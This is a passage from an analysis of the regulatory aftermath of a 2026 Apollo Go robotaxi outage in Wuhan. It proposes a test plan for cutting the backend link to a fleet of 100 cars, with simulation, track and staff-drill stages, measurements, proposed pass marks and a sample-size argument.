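The revision also predates the outage, since the Ministry of Public Security published a proposal in 2021. In late November 2026, the revision was still a draft that lawmakers had read once.

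### What the outage did prompt

The outage most clearly affected permission to operate. Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. News outlets reported that month that new licences for driverless cars in China had been halted. The halt ended in July. Its timing makes the outage a likely reason but does not prove the connection. The halt applied to new licences, which is consistent with 王's account of Apollo Go cars carrying passengers in other cities in June.

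Customers in parts of Wuhan could order cars again from August, after a gap of about four months, according to FintecDaily. In late November, 虎嗅网 was still reporting on road tests ahead of a phased return, so Apollo Go had not restored the service it ran in March. The August service was probably a small first stage, or the company may have cut it back since.

| Measure | Started before the outage? | Position in late November 2026 |
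| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 | Yes, in 2025 | Issued, takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
| Revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law | Yes, with a proposal in 2021 | Draft, after its first reading |
| Shanghai's new testing measures | Unclear; they follow measures from 2021 | In force |
| Halt in new licences | No | Ended in July |
| Suspension of Apollo Go in Wuhan | No | Partly lifted; a wider return was in preparation |

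### A test plan: cutting the backend to 100 cars

No rule described above requires a company to show what happens when its whole fleet loses the backend. The plan below would show this. All its numbers, including the pass marks, are proposals.

The test has three parts, because no assessor can safely stop 100 cars on a working ring road.

The simulation contains a 30-kilometre ring road with an exit every 2 kilometres in each direction and long stretches without a shoulder. One hundred robotaxis running the same automated driving software as the real fleet drive at 60 km/h among other vehicles at 80 km/h.

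**The track test** uses ten real cars on a closed road, with soft dummy vehicles around them. It mainly checks the simulation. If the real cars brake harder than the simulated ones or take a different lane, the assessor has to correct the simulator before trusting its results.

**The staff drill** uses the real call centre and field crews. One hundred volunteers sit in taxis parked in safe places around the city. Each has a card showing the road and lane where their car has supposedly stopped, based on the simulation. They call for help however they like, and crews have to drive to them. Police take part on a separate test number so the drill does not block the 122 line.

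ISO 7856 (ISO, 2025) sets out requirements and test procedures for remote support of low-speed automated vehicles. An assessor could use parts of it to evaluate the remote staff's work, but would have to add tests for higher speeds and a large fleet.

The test itself could run as follows:

1. Cut the link to one car and record what the car and the staff do. This is the comparison for everything that follows.
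2. On an evening that the staff do not know in advance, cut the link to all 100 cars at the same moment. On the track and in the drill, do this at a copy of the backend, so that customers' cars are not affected.
3. Keep it off for two hours. A shorter cut would hide the problems that appear when people call a second time.
4. Restore the link and check whether any car starts to move while someone is standing near it.
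5. Repeat the simulation and the track test with other faults.

The last step is necessary because nobody has published the cause of the Wuhan outage, and a plan that assumes one cause could miss the real one. The other faults should include a link that drops and returns every 20 seconds, a failure that affects only a third of the fleet, and a backend that stays online but sends every car the same wrong instruction. The student whose car stopped four or five times before it stopped for good may have experienced something like the first fault.

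If a measurement gets worse between the first step and the second, the cause is the number of cars. The wait for an agent will almost certainly get longer, but the choice of lane should hardly change, since each car makes it alone.

A test with one car would never reveal some of the less obvious fleet effects, such as crowding at exits. Suppose every car heads for the next exit. The ring has 30 exits, counting both directions, so each gets an average of 3.3 cars. But the cars are not evenly spaced. If their positions are random, at least one exit gets eight or more cars in roughly four runs out of ten. A ramp with room for three stopped taxis would then fill up, and the rest would queue back onto the ring road.

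### What to measure

Each measurement needs a clear start and end, or the operator and the assessor will get different results from the same evening.

| Measure | Start | End | Proposed pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping place | Link cut | Car stands still | No healthy car in the fast lane; at most 10 of 100 in any live lane |
| Time in a live lane | Car stands still in the lane | Car has left the lane | 30 minutes for every car |
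| Time to a human voice | Passenger's first attempt to call | A person answers | 1 minute in a live lane, 10 minutes elsewhere |
| Time to rescue | Car stands still | Passenger is in a safe place | 30 minutes in a live lane, 60 minutes elsewhere |

The assessor should not count a recorded message as a human voice or a crew's departure as a rescue. A "healthy" car can still sense its surroundings, steer and brake. Crews cannot practise in real traffic during the drill, so the assessor should add a fixed time, agreed with the police beforehand, for closing a lane.

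The simulation should also count collisions and near misses while the cars look for a place to stop. Otherwise a company could pass the test with cars that swerve across three lanes to get out of the way.

The pass marks apply to the slowest cases because averages can hide them. If 95 passengers reach an agent in 20 seconds and 5 wait an hour, the average wait is 3 minutes and 19 seconds, which looks acceptable even though five people may have spent an hour stopped in a fast lane.

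A total is useful for comparing two designs. The comparison here uses the 15 field crews from the earlier clearance example, at half an hour per car, and assumes the link stays down.

- **Every car brakes in its lane.** Fifteen cars leave every half hour, and the last 10 leave after 210 minutes. Together, the cars spend 15 × (30 + 60 + 90 + 120 + 150 + 180) + 10 × 210 = 11,550 minutes in live lanes.
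- **Ninety cars reach an exit or a shoulder and ten do not.** The crews go to those ten first and clear them all in one round. The total is 10 × 30 = 300 minutes.

The better stopping rule reduces the total by more than 97% without adding crews. If the cars braked in their lanes, the operator would have to clear each one in an average of three minutes to get the same result. An assessor who can test only one part of this plan should therefore start with where the cars stop, which is also the cheapest part to test.

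### How many runs are enough

A single test run without a failure is weak evidence that the cars stop safely. If 1% of healthy cars stopped in the fast lane, an assessor could easily watch 100 stops without seeing it happen. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent stops is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls to about 5% at *n* = 299. To be 95% confident that the true share is below 1%, an assessor therefore needs 299 stops without a failure, or 30 runs with ten cars on the track.

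Cars tested together may not be independent trials. A hundred cars with the same software, in the same weather, facing the same fault, may all succeed or fail for the same reason. In the worst case, the whole run counts as one trial of that fault. Further runs are more useful if they vary the fault, the traffic, the weather and the point where the link fails than if they repeat the same conditions with more cars.

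The results also apply only to the software that the assessor tested. The June draft lists the ADS software and the minimal risk strategy among the features that determine whether two cars are the same type, so a manufacturer that changes how its cars stop may need to have them checked again. The city that licenses the fleet could require a new drill at the same time, and whenever the operator adds many cars or cuts its staff.
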